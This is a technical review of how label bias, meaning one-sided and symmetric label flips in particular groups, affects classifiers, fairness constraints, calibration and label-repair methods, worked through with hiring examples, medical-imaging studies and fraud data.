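FT Transformer was more robust to targeted noise than XGBoost, the most robust of the standard tree-based models. Its best version had the higher AUC on 10 of 13 datasets, and it lost a third less AUC on average. However, its results depended much more on its settings. The standard deviation in accuracy between versions was 6.2%, compared with 2.0% for XGBoost.

Jackson and colleagues hypothesize that FT Transformer gives less weight to corrupted inputs, while tree-based models concentrate on them. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment, which corrupted the labels and left the inputs unchanged. Nothing in the training data marks a flipped label as wrong, so a model that learned the corrupted data perfectly would also learn the shifted cut-off.

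Based on the cut-off argument, a model might also change less because it fails to learn that the subgroup's labels follow a different pattern. That failure would help if the labels are biased, but would be a fault if the groups really differ. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how well each model's internal features predict the subgroup.

Some of the models that appear robust were weak to begin with. MixUp, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, changed little under targeted noise but was only 77% accurate on the original labels.

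Models designed to be fair have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues tested three methods that add a fairness constraint to a tree-based model, and specified in each one which feature determined the noise.

| Method | How it searches for a fair model | Result under targeted noise |
|---|---|---|
| FairEG | Combines several models by repeated reweighting | AUC fell by 0.8–3.6%, but started 24% below CatBoost's |
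| FairGS | Tries a fixed grid of penalties for unfairness | With an equalized odds constraint, the equal opportunity gap grew by 169% |
| FairRS | Tries random penalties for unfairness | The equalized odds measure rose by more than 300%, and AUC fell by 4.6% |

Constraints based on demographic parity were generally more stable than those based on equalized odds, which makes sense because demographic parity doesn't depend on the corrupted labels. The constraints also protected only the group they were applied to. In the unemployment data, when the constraint and the noise applied to different attributes, the equalized odds measure for the racial minority worsened by 40%.

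### Medical images with visible and invisible groups

Researchers can study proxies more directly with images, because some show a person's group clearly and others barely show it. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a patient's sex, age, race or skin type from medical images. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

The researchers then changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative in each of eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where a classifier predicting the group from the images had an AUC above 0.9, and mostly in the mislabelled group. In models trained on corrupted labels, the internal features also contained more information about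 the group when the images did. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant link between the two.

The cut-off argument gives similar results. At a flip rate of 0.25, the cut-off for a visible group rises to 0.67. If the group is invisible and makes up half the patients, the cut-off rises for everyone, but only to 0.57, which may be too small a change to detect.

However, all six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 come from chest X-rays, and the other five come from skin or retina images, so the experiment also compares different kinds of images and diseases. The retina dataset is the smallest, which makes any real loss harder to detect.

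Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one collection of mammograms throughout. Their model classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They formed visible groups by scanner manufacturer, which a classifier could identify perfectly, and invisible groups by randomly dividing the same images into thirds. In one group at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two dense categories and relabelled them "not dense".

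They also replaced the usual cut-off of 0.5 with one that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on validation data. They set this cut-off twice, once using correct labels and once using corrupted ones. The table shows the true positive rate of the mislabelled group.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No flips | Flips, cut-off set on correct labels | Flips, cut-off set on corrupted labels |
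|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third (invisible) | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% |
| Fujifilm scanners | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE scanners | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic scanners | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% |

The result for the small visible groups matches the cut-off argument. The flips lowered the model's scores for Fujifilm images, but the common cut-off depended mostly on the Hologic images and stayed too high for Fujifilm. The other manufacturers' true positive rates hardly changed.

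When the mislabelled group was Hologic, the cut-off could move with the scores, so correct validation labels removed almost all the harm even though the model had learned from wrong labels. This suggests that a small set of reliable labels may be enough to correct the cut-off for a group that dominates the data.

Corrupted validation labels made the problem much worse. After the flips, about a fifth of the images labelled "not dense" actually showed dense tissue. A perfect model would flag all of them and appear to have a false positive rate of nearly 20%. To bring that rate down to 10%, Stanley and colleagues' procedure had to raise the cut-off until the model missed about half of the dense cases, which is close to the 52% they measured. The random thirds were affected in the same way, but less, and all three lost about 9 points although only one had wrong labels.

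### Wrong outlines instead of wrong classes

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, extended the question to models that outline objects in images. In one experiment, they used photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, while leaving the men's outlines correct. This amounts to one-sided label flipping at the pixel level, because each pixel in the strip just inside the original outline changes from positive to negative.

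Accuracy here is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the overlap was 5.5 points lower for women than for men. The gap was 17 points with three quarters shrunk and 21 points with all shrunk. The sharp rise past the halfway mark fits the cut-off argument, because a pixel inside the correct outline keeps a positive label in most images until more than half of the outlines are wrong.

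The model's internal features also separated men from women more strongly as the bias grew. The distance between the average features of men and women rose from 7.5 with correct outlines to 19.0 when every woman's outline was shrunk. Jones and colleagues found that visible groups make bias easier to learn, and this result suggests that biased labels in turn make a model encode the group more strongly.

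Testing on the corrupted outlines would have hidden the worst damage. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against them fell from 11.4 to 10 points, while the real gap tripled. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of the women's outlines instead, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the real gap was 1.7.

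## Whether fairness constraints help when labels are corrupted

A fairness constraint is a condition that a model must meet during training, such as equal true positive rates in both groups. Training searches for the model with the fewest mistakes that meets this condition. A developer who has only corrupted labels must use them both to count mistakes and to check the true positive rates.

Blum and Stangl proved that training on corrupted labels with an equal opportunity constraint can produce the same classifier as training on correct labels. Wang and colleagues argued that the same constraint can make a model useless. Both can be right because they consider labels flipped in different directions.

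### A constraint that undoes the bias

Blum and Stangl's theorem is about the best classifier, meaning the most accurate one possible on the correct labels. It rests on four assumptions:

- The best classifier picks the same share of each group.
- It is wrong about the same share η of each group, with η below one half, and these errors fall at random. Together with the first assumption, this makes the groups' base rates equal.
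- The bias turns positive labels negative in the disadvantaged group only, with probability ν, whatever the person's features.
- The model can apply a separate rule to each group and has unlimited training data.

Records may also be missing from the disadvantaged group, with β⁺ and β⁻ again the probabilities that a positive or a negative case stays in the data. If r is that group's share of the population, the equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier when two inequalities hold:

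(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁺(1 − 2ν) − ηβ⁻] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁻ − ηβ⁺(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best classifier makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted data than a model that rejects everyone in both groups. The second compares it with a model that accepts everyone. If no records are missing, the second always holds and the first simplifies to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

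Suppose a firm has records of 200 men and 100 women. The best classifier picks half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people, so 40 of the 50 women it picks are suitable, and so are 10 of the 50 it rejects. A biased manager then flips half of the women's positive labels to negative. This leaves positive labels for only 20 of the 50 women the classifier picks and 5 of the 50 it rejects.

| Model | Mistakes by the corrupted labels | Mistakes by the correct labels | Equal opportunity on the corrupted labels |
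|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 75 | 60 | Yes (80% and 80%) |
| Best rule for men, rejects all women | 65 | 90 | No (80% and 0%) |
| Rejects everyone | 125 | 150 | Yes |
| Accepts everyone | 175 | 150 | Yes |

Without a constraint, training selects the second model, which rejects every woman. The constraint rules that model out, because a model that rejects all the women must now reject all the men too. Rejecting everyone would make 10 fewer mistakes on the women's corrupted labels but 60 more on the men's. Training therefore selects the best classifier, and accuracy on the correct labels rises from 70% to 80%. This result is consistent with the inequality, which holds here because 0.6 is greater than 0.27.

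The proof that no other model does better has three steps:

1. The best classifier satisfies the constraint on the corrupted data, because one-sided flips that ignore the features don't change the measured true positive rate.
2. Take any other model that satisfies the constraint. If its rule for a group both rejects some people the best classifier would pick and picks some it would reject, undoing a little of each can keep the true positive rate fixed and reduce the mistakes. The only models left to consider depart from the best classifier in one direction, by the same amount in both groups.
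3. The number of mistakes changes in a straight line as such a model moves from the best classifier towards rejecting everyone or accepting everyone. The minimum must therefore be at one end of the line, and the two inequalities ensure that it is at the best classifier.

The constraint fails if the outcome is too hard to predict. Suppose there are still 200 men and 100 women, but the best classifier is wrong about 40% of people and 60% of the women's positive labels are flipped. The inequality no longer holds, because 0.2 is less than 0.24. On the corrupted labels, the best classifier makes 126 mistakes and a model that rejects everyone makes 120, so constrained training rejects everyone. Unconstrained training would have rejected all the women but not all the men, so the constraint makes the men worse off without helping any women.

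A large advantaged group makes this outcome less likely, because rejecting everyone would then produce more errors on correctly labeled people. Blum and Stangl calculate that if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population, the constraint works at any flip rate below 1 as long as η is below a quarter. If the group is at most a quarter of the population, η only has to be below a third.

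Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, confirm by a different proof that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the error vary from person to person up to a fixed limit. This extension needs a separate assumption that the best classifier has equal true positive rates in both groups. They treat this as a consequence of equal base rates and equal selection rates, but a classifier that selects half of each group and is wrong about 10% of women and 20% of men, with its errors split evenly between false positives and false negatives, has a true positive rate of 90% for women and 80% for men.

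Another of their theorems drops the assumptions about how the errors are spread and instead requires the best classifier to be robust, meaning that it stays the most accurate when the probabilities of a positive label are distorted by up to roughly ε. If no records are missing, their condition reduces to rν ≤ ε. Flipping 30% of the positive labels (ν = 0.3) in a group that makes up a fifth of the population (r = 0.2) would therefore require ε to be at least 0.06.

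### Equalized odds, demographic parity and reweighting

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which one-sided flips distort. In the first example, the best classifier has a measured false positive rate of 20% for men (20 of 100) and 40% for women (30 of 75), because 20 of the women it correctly picks now count as false positives. The constraint therefore excludes the best classifier.

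In this example, the equalized odds constraint instead selects a model that treats women correctly and men worse. To match the women's apparent false positive rate of 40%, the model accepts about 27 of the 100 men whom the best classifier would reject. To keep the true positive rates equal, it rejects about 7 of the 100 men whom the best classifier would accept. Its accuracy is 80% for women, 70% for men and 73% overall, slightly better than the 70% overall without a constraint.

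Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity can't correct flipped labels, but their example removes records instead. In it, half of the women are suitable, half of the suitable women's records disappear, and a perfect classifier then picks a third of the remaining women but half of the men. Flips alone don't cause this problem because they change nobody's features, so the best classifier still picks the same share of each group and satisfies demographic parity.

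The conditions that Sharma and Deshpande derive for demographic parity support this. If no records are missing, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity, so demographic parity would also recover the best classifier in the first example. Simulations by Wick and colleagues also support this. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) summarises them as showing that demographic parity imposed on biased labels could increase accuracy on the clean ones.

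Equal opportunity still has an advantage over demographic parity when the groups' base rates really differ. If the features determine who is suitable, a perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it selects a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, which violates demographic parity.

Blum and Stangl also analyse a remedy that uses no constraint. The developer gives every positive label in the disadvantaged group extra weight, so that the weighted share of positives matches the other group's. In the first example the weight is 3, so the women's 25 positive labels count as 75, equal to their 75 negative labels. Among the 50 women whom the best classifier picks, the 20 positive labels now count as 60, against 30 negative ones, so the model accepts these women.

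Reweighting fails if missing records mask the effect of the flips. Suppose a quarter of the women are suitable, half of the suitable women's labels are flipped to negative, and two thirds of the unsuitable women's records are missing. A quarter of the women's remaining labels are positive, so the developer sees nothing to correct. Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier in such cases if the two inequalities hold.

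### When the constraint damages the model

Wang and colleagues consider two groups that are identical except for their labels. One group's labels are correct, and the other's are flipped symmetrically at a rate e. By their Theorem 1, a classifier with equal true positive rates on these labels must be uninformative, meaning that it picks the same share of suitable and unsuitable people.

Their proof contains the same mistaken step as their Lemma 1, but a correct proof is short if a single classifier serves both groups. Because the groups are identical, its real true and false positive rates, T and F, are the same in both. In the group with flips, the measured true positive rate is (1 − a)T + aF, where a is again the share of positive labels that are wrong. Setting this equal to T, the rate in the other group, gives

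a(T − F) = 0.

Symmetric flips make a greater than zero, so T must equal F.

If the model can apply a separate rule to each group instead of one shared classifier, it doesn't have to become uninformative, but the constraint still does harm. Suppose there are 200 men and 100 women, half of each group is suitable, and the features determine who is suitable. If the labels of 30% of the suitable women and 30% of the unsuitable women are flipped, a perfect model has a measured true positive rate of 100% for men and 70% for women. The model that closes this gap with the fewest errors on the corrupted labels classifies every man correctly and accepts every woman. With 150 people in each group, it would instead classify every woman correctly and reject 30% of the suitable men.

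Symmetric flips below 50% don't move the cut-off, so unconstrained training would have found the perfect model in both cases. The problem that the constraint corrects therefore didn't come from the training labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on the Adult dataset, applying their 30% symmetric flips only to women's labels. They trained one model without a fairness constraint and one constrained to have equal true positive rates. The published rates fit the published accuracies only if "positive" means an income of $50,000 or less, so the table restates the rates by income.

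| | Women, no constraint | Women, with constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |
| Low earners classified correctly | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| High earners classified correctly | 46.65% | 21.89% | 53.19% | 15.68% |

Accuracy understates the damage. The constrained model misses most of the high earners in both groups, and for women it is no more accurate than a model that always predicts a low income.

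The size of the drop suggests that the constraint acted mainly through the high-income label. Few women in Adult have a high income, so after the flips about 77% of the women's high-income labels are wrong. Measured on those labels, the unconstrained model would appear to identify only about 13% of high-earning women, compared with 53% of high-earning men. A model can close most of that gap by missing more high-earning men. For low earners, the apparent rates are about 95% for women and 92% for men, which leaves little for a constraint to correct. Wang and colleagues report similar trends when they equalise the rates between women and men for both high and low earners.

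### The direction of the flips

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with Blum and Stangl's, and the difference that matters is whether negative labels can become positive. At one point they describe Blum and Stangl's result as applying to noise that is uniform across groups, but Blum and Stangl's flips also affect only one group.

If labels change only from positive to negative, everyone who still has a positive label deserves it, so a constraint on true positive rates compares only suitable people. If some negative labels become positive, a good model rejects the unsuitable people who now have a positive label, which makes its true positive rate in that group look too low.

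| Flips in one group | Training without a constraint | Effect of requiring equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | Raises the cut-off for the group, and may reject all of it | Keeps the best classifier, and recovers it if the first inequality holds |
| Negative to positive | Lowers the cut-off for the group | Rules out the best classifier |
| Both, at the same rate below 50% | Keeps the best classifier | Rules out the best classifier |

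The second row corresponds to another of Wang and colleagues' examples, in which group A has correct labels and each negative label in group B becomes positive with probability 0.7. The best model with equal true positive rates on these labels finds only half of the suitable people in group A, although a simple rule could find all of them.

When the positive label is harmful, as in fraud detection, discrimination flips some correct negative labels to positive. The remedy is to equalise false positive rates across groups, because everyone who still has a negative label deserves it. More generally, the constraint should be computed on people with the label that the bias removes but never wrongly assigns. Developers therefore need to know the direction of the errors, which they can't determine from the labels alone.

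### Unequal groups and limited data

Akpinar and colleagues tested a related case from Blum and Stangl's theory, in which positive records of the disadvantaged group are missing but no labels are flipped. According to the theory, equalized odds should recover the best classifier in this case. They generated artificial data with 20% of people in the disadvantaged group, set η to 0.4, and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters. They averaged each result over 50 runs.

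| Training examples | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive records missing, agreement within that group was only about 64%. Even with 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model did better when 20% or fewer of those records were missing. A constraint adds estimation error because the true positive rate of a small group is hard to measure, so it helps only when the bias is large enough to outweigh that error. The outcome in these data is nearly unpredictable, and an easier task would probably need less data.

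Unequal base rates did more damage than small samples. With 30,000 training examples, 40% of the positive records missing, and base rates of 50% in the disadvantaged group and 80% in the other, agreement within the disadvantaged group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. At η = 0.4, the best classifier's true positive rate is 60% in the disadvantaged group and 86% in the other, so any constraint requiring equal true positive rates rules out that classifier. The problem disappears if η is zero. Equal base rates therefore matter most when outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending.

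Akpinar and colleagues also varied the label noise and found that equalized odds did worse the more the noise differed between the groups. This doesn't test Blum and Stangl's claim about equal opportunity, because the experiment used only equalized odds. Also, even when they varied the noise for positives alone, they flipped the best classifier's answers rather than the labels people would have had in an unbiased record. Under such flips, the best classifier would fail equal opportunity as well.

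*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) is a broader comparison that does use one-sided flips. Sharma et al. tested nine fairness methods, eight of them from the widely used software toolkit AI Fairness 360, on Adult, COMPAS, German credit, the Portuguese bank-marketing data and one artificial dataset. They flipped the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data only, at ten rates from 0 to 0.9, and repeated everything five times.

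They call a method stable if its error rate and unfairness change little as the bias grows. Three methods were stable across the datasets:

- Reweighing gives each combination of group and label a weight that makes the two statistically independent.
- Adaptive reweighing, the method of Jiang and Nachum, adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model meets a fairness constraint.
- Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models with changing penalties for unfairness and chooses among them at random for each prediction.

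The prejudice remover, which adds a penalty for dependence on the sensitive attribute, was so unstable on COMPAS that some of its results fell outside the plotted range. Grid search was also very unstable, although it addresses the same problem as exponentiated gradient and differs mainly in returning a single model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data are biased. The grid-search version also became much less fair under targeted noise in Jackson and colleagues' experiments.

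Logistic regression with no fairness method was also reasonably stable, and often fairer than many methods designed to be fair. A developer who picks a fairness method without testing it against this kind of bias could therefore end up with a less fair model than if they had used none.

The results fit the theory only loosely. Exponentiated gradient ran with an equalized odds constraint, which can't recover the best classifier after one-sided flips. But stability is a weaker requirement than recovery, and in the hiring example equalized odds led to a moderate loss rather than a collapse. Most of the averages that Sharma and colleagues report come from their 100 settings with missing records, and their mathematical guarantee for reweighing also concerns missing records. The guarantee assumes that, within each combination of group and label, the distribution of features is the same before and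 after the bias. Removing records at random preserves this, but flipping labels doesn't, because it adds suitable people to those labeled negative.

### Calibration across groups

Many systems produce a risk score and leave the decision to a person. A natural requirement for these scores is group sufficiency, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, regardless of group. Zhang and colleagues show that when flip rates differ between groups, a model that meets this requirement on corrupted labels will usually fail it on correct ones.

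With two classes, the reason takes one line. Suppose a share s of the people with a given score have a positive corrupted label. With d and u as the flip rates in their group, the share who are really positive is

(s − u) / (1 − d − u).

If 20% of suitable women are labeled unsuitable and the men's labels are correct, then at a score where 40% of each group is labeled suitable, a man has a 40% chance of being suitable and a woman has a 50% chance. An employer who treats equal scores equally would undervalue every woman with that score.

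Flipping labels does not distort every score. For example, symmetric flips leave a share of 50% unchanged, whatever the flip rate. If both groups have the same flip rates, the same formula applies to both, so a score that is equally calibrated on corrupted labels is also equally calibrated on correct ones. Equal flip rates do not guarantee this for equalized odds unless the base rates are also equal.

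Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated to its own labels, so this problem can arise even without a fairness constraint. Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty to counter it. During training, two small auxiliary models estimate the correct label, one from the score alone and the other from the score and the group. If knowing the group improves the estimate, the same score means different things in different groups, and the penalty grows. The method corrects both estimates for the flip rates, which the developer must know or estimate.

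In tests on eight datasets of tables, images and text, with both injected and real label errors, the penalty reduced the calibration gap by up to 7.2% without a significant loss of overall accuracy. The model doesn't need a person's group as an input when it makes a prediction.

### Losses that allow for the flips

If the flip rates are known, a developer can correct the training objective itself. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. Write L₊ for the loss if the correct label is positive and L₋ for the loss if it is negative. Wang and colleagues use a method from earlier work on label noise and apply it with separate rates for each group. They replace the loss for a person with a positive corrupted label by

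[(1 − u)L₊ − dL₋] / (1 − d − u),

and swap the roles of the two classes for a negative label. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label.

For the women in the first hiring example, d = 0.5 and u = 0, so the loss for a positive label becomes 2L₊ − L₋ and the loss for a negative label stays L₋. Each mistake counts as 1. The best classifier picks 50 women, of whom 20 have positive labels and 30 have negative ones. Accepting them all gives a total loss of 20 × (−1) + 30 × 1 = 10, and rejecting them all gives 20 × 2 + 30 × 0 = 40. Since 40 of the 50 women are suitable, these totals equal the numbers of real mistakes, even though the calculation uses only corrupted labels.

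Wang and colleagues combine this loss with corrected fairness constraints. The constraint correction relies on their faulty Lemma 1, so only the loss has a sound derivation. Their second method, group-weighted peer loss, subtracts the loss on one person's features randomly paired with another person's label. This removes any benefit from predicting the same outcome for everyone. The method needs only the sum of the two flip rates in each group and a setting that the developer tunes.

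The table shows results for two datasets with flips in both groups and both directions. The violation is the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, measured on the original labels.

| Training method | Adult: violation | Adult: accuracy | German credit: violation | German credit: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 8.4% | 76.1% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Corrected loss, true flip rates | 1.5% | 81.2% | 11.8% | 68.5% |
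| Corrected loss, estimated rates | 1.4% | 76.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Peer loss, true flip rates | 1.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Peer loss, estimated rates | 1.7% | 75.1% | 1.6% | 70.5% |

On Adult, every version greatly reduced unfairness, but most of the gain in accuracy depended on knowing the true flip rates. On German credit, the corrected loss made unfairness much worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the dataset's small size. The peer loss got a perfect fairness score there, but so would a model that called everyone a good risk, and that model would be about 70% accurate because about 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks.

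The correction can also increase the fairness violation when noise is low. With symmetric flips of 10% for the women in Adult, the violation was 3.9% with the ordinary loss and 5.2% with the corrected one. With flips of 40%, the correction reduced it from 5.1% to 1.1%. Dividing by 1 − d − u magnifies chance variation as well as the signal, and a wrong estimate of the flip rates adds bias. Wang and colleagues warn that correcting labels that were already accurate could create more inequality.

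### Adding noise to balance the groups

Several of the problems above arise because flip rates differ between groups. A possible remedy, though an odd one, would be to flip some labels in the group with correct labels until the rates match. This is much easier than repairing the corrupted labels because it doesn't require finding out which labels are wrong.

For symmetric flips, corrupting the other group's labels at the same rate works in principle. In the example with 30% flips for women, flipping 30% of the men's labels as well would give a perfect model a measured true positive rate of 70% in both groups. The model would satisfy the equal opportunity constraint and still make the fewest mistakes on the corrupted labels. However, the men's labels would also become less informative, so the model would need more data. The groups must also have equal base rates, or the same flips will distort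 their true positive rates by different amounts.

When flips are one-sided, balancing removes the difference between the groups but leaves both with the same bias. If the firm in the first hiring example flipped half of the suitable men's labels to match the women's, only 40 of the 100 men whom the best classifier picks would keep a positive label, and a model with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject everyone. The firm would also have to halve the cut-off to 0.25. Choosing the cut-off and choosing how many of the men's labels to flip both require an estimate of how many of the women's labels are wrong.

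## Testing methods that repair labels

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong could try to repair them before training a model, by changing the suspicious labels, removing them or giving them less weight. Nobody can check the result on a real hiring record, because nobody knows which applicants the manager misjudged. But a researcher who flipped the labels knows which ones are wrong, and can count how many of them a method found and how many correct labels it wrongly treated as errors.

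### Reweighting without changing labels

In 2019, Jiang and Nachum proposed a repair that leaves every label as it is, partly because a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data. Their method trains a model and checks how often the model picks people from each group. If the model picks too few from one group, the method gives that group's positive labels more weight and its negative labels less, then trains again. It repeats this until the model picks about the same share of people from each group.

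They prove that the right weights recover the true labelling if the biased labels stay as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias permits. For demographic parity, this means that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. With a factor of one quarter, a woman whose chance of a positive label should be 50% gets 20%, but a woman who should have 99% still gets 96%. The assumption therefore fits a labeller whose prejudice mainly affects close decisions, but not the manager in the hiring record, who rejected women who were clearly suitable.

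Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A tenth of the images already showed a 2, so about 18% of the labels were now wrong. Ordinary training on these labels gave 88.2% accuracy on correctly labeled test images. Reweighting raised it to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on correct labels. The best of the other methods they tried reached 94.1%.

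The result is encouraging because the overwriting labeled clearly written 7s as 2s, which breaks the method's assumption. However, Jiang and Nachum gave the method the correct share of 2s, 10%. A firm with a biased hiring record doesn't know what share of women should have a positive label.

### Six ways of correcting labels

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested six existing methods that change labels. The methods come from general research on label noise and were not designed to make models fairer.

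| Method | How it corrects labels |
|---|---|
| Bayesian entropy | Trains several Bayesian classifiers on different samples, changes labels that they confidently disagree with, and repeats |
| Polishing | Trains several models on different samples and replaces each label with their majority vote |
| Self-training | Sets suspicious labels aside, trains a model on the rest, and relabels the likeliest errors step by step |
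| Clustering-based | Sorts similar cases into clusters many times and gives each case the label that its clusters favour |
| Ordering-based | Lets a set of models vote, ranks the labels they reject by the size of the majority, and changes the highest-ranked ones |
| Hybrid | Trusts labels that match their cluster, trains two different models on them, and relabels other cases where both models agree |

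The researchers injected bias into nine OpenML datasets with their two overwriting rules, at a range of rates. They then applied each repair method to the corrupted training labels and trained logistic regression on the original, corrupted and corrected versions. They measured each repair by its "reconstruction score", the share of all labels that matched the originals after the repair. They also compared each model's AUC with its gap in false positive rates between the groups.

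Ordering-based correction had the highest reconstruction score under both rules, but its models hardly differed from models trained on the corrupted labels. Clustering-based correction restored fewer labels and kept the gap small even at the highest rates, but its AUC was lower. The hybrid method gave the best trade-off, improving both AUC and the gap on the original test labels. Polishing and self-training helped slightly, while Bayesian entropy correction had a low AUC and a small gap.

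Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that predictions count as fair under this measure if two groups have equally high false positive rates, however inaccurate the predictions are.

They acknowledge two limitations. The choice of group and positive class was arbitrary, and all predictions used a single threshold of 0.5. The threshold affects the gap but not the AUC. The women whose estimated chance of being suitable fell from 60% to 48% in the earlier example would be rejected at 0.5, but a firm that interviews everyone above 0.4 would still interview them. How useful a repair appears could therefore depend on the threshold.

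### Why restoring labels may not help

Most labels in a corrupted dataset are still correct, so even a repair method that changes nothing can get a high reconstruction score. The table shows this for the hiring record, in which 30 of the 200 labels are wrong. It is based on the assumptions that the features determine who is suitable and that the model has access to each applicant's sex.

| Repair | Wrong labels left | Reconstruction score | Model trained on the result |
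|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 85% | Rejects every woman |
| Restores four of the suitable women's labels | 26 | 87% | Rejects every woman |
| Restores all 30, but marks 20 unsuitable men and 20 unsuitable women as suitable | 40 | 80% | Classifies everyone correctly |

After the repair in the second row, 174 of the 200 labels are correct, but more than half of the suitable women still have a negative label. The repair in the third row leaves more errors, but they are spread evenly between the sexes and don't outnumber the correct labels in any group of similar applicants.

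A majority vote could even make the hiring record worse. Only 20 of the 50 suitable women have a positive label, so models trained with the applicants' sex would predict a negative label for all 50, and the vote would raise the number of errors from 30 to 50. If the data did not reveal sex, directly or indirectly, the models would treat all 100 suitable applicants alike. Of these, 70 have a positive label, so the vote would correct all 30 wrong labels.

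Ordering-based correction may have performed poorly for a similar reason. Its voting models learn from the biased labels, so they tend to reproduce the bias.

### Adding fairness to the repair

*Fair-OBNC* adapts ordering-based correction in two main ways. The voting models don't use the sensitive attribute, and the method changes a label only if this brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. It stops when it reaches a maximum number of changes, when the remaining disagreements are too weak, or when the gap between those shares is small enough.

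The test used the bank-account fraud data and flipped labels only for applicants aged 50 or over. The next table gives reconstruction scores for the condition that marks honest older applicants as fraudulent. The scores for the three methods are averages over 50 random settings. The first row is calculated from the flip rates, assuming the two age groups are the same size.

| Repair | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
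|---|---|---|---|
| None (calculated) | 97.5% | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| Ordering-based correction | 75.2% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Massaging | 97.4% | 94.9% | 89.9% |
| *Fair-OBNC* | 97.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% |

Only the new method did better than leaving the labels alone. At the 20% rate, it reduced the number of wrong labels by about a quarter. Ordering-based correction changed about 27% of all labels on average, far more than were wrong. The user has to choose how many labels it changes, and outside a simulation nobody knows the right number.

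Massaging, Kamiran and Calders's relabelling method, did no better than no repair because it equalised the groups partly by mislabelling younger applicants. At the 20% flip rate, it removed about half of the false fraud labels from older applicants and added about as many to younger ones. Both groups ended up with a recorded fraud rate of around 11%, although the true rate was just over 1%.

The new method had a milder version of this problem. It reduced the share of honest older applicants with a fraud label from 20% to 11.3%, but gave false fraud labels to 3.8% of honest younger applicants. It also removed 24% of the correct fraud labels among older applicants, which the injection had not changed.

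When the flips instead relabeled real fraud by older applicants as non-fraud, the method restored almost none of the flipped labels. At the 20% flip rate, 19.4% of the group's fraud labels were still missing after the repair. The reconstruction score was 99.8% even so, because fraud is so rare that the flips had changed few labels.

The researchers also trained models on the repaired labels and had each model flag the riskiest 1% of applications. In the condition with false fraud labels, the new method made the groups' shares of flagged applications much more equal than training on corrupted labels did. The parity ratio rose by 150% on average, but the models caught slightly less fraud. Prevalence sampling, which resamples the data until both groups have the same share of positive labels, was about as fair as the new method.

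After massaging, the models flagged only younger applicants, even though both groups now had the same rate of positive labels. Massaging had changed the labels of the younger applicants who looked most like fraudsters, so the models could probably learn the new labels with great confidence.

*GFLC* extends the idea by repairing labels with a graph that links each applicant to the most similar ones. On the same fraud data, it reports a better trade-off between performance and demographic parity than its predecessor, especially at high flip rates.

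### Looking for errors in each group separately

Confident learning is a general method for finding wrong labels. It uses a model trained on other people's data to estimate each person's probability of a positive label. It treats a negative label as suspicious if the person's probability is at least the average among people with positive labels, and a positive label as suspicious if the probability is at most the average among people with negative labels.

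*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) applies these steps to each group separately and removes the suspicious cases from the data.

In the hiring record, the method finds the wrong labels only when men and women have separate averages. An ideal model of the women's labels gives each suitable woman a probability of 0.4 and each unsuitable woman 0. The average probability is 0.4 among women with positive labels and 0.15 among women with negative ones. All 30 wrongly rejected women reach the positive average, so the method removes exactly the 30 wrong labels. If men and women shared one pair of averages, the positive average would be 0.83 and the method would miss all 30 errors.

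Li and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 artificial people with two features each. They flipped 40% of the positive labels in the minority group, 20% of the negative labels in the majority group, and 5% of the remaining labels in each group. Their method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, and more of the labels it removed were wrong. Ordinary confident learning left the minority group with a higher share of wrongly negative labels than removing people at random would have.

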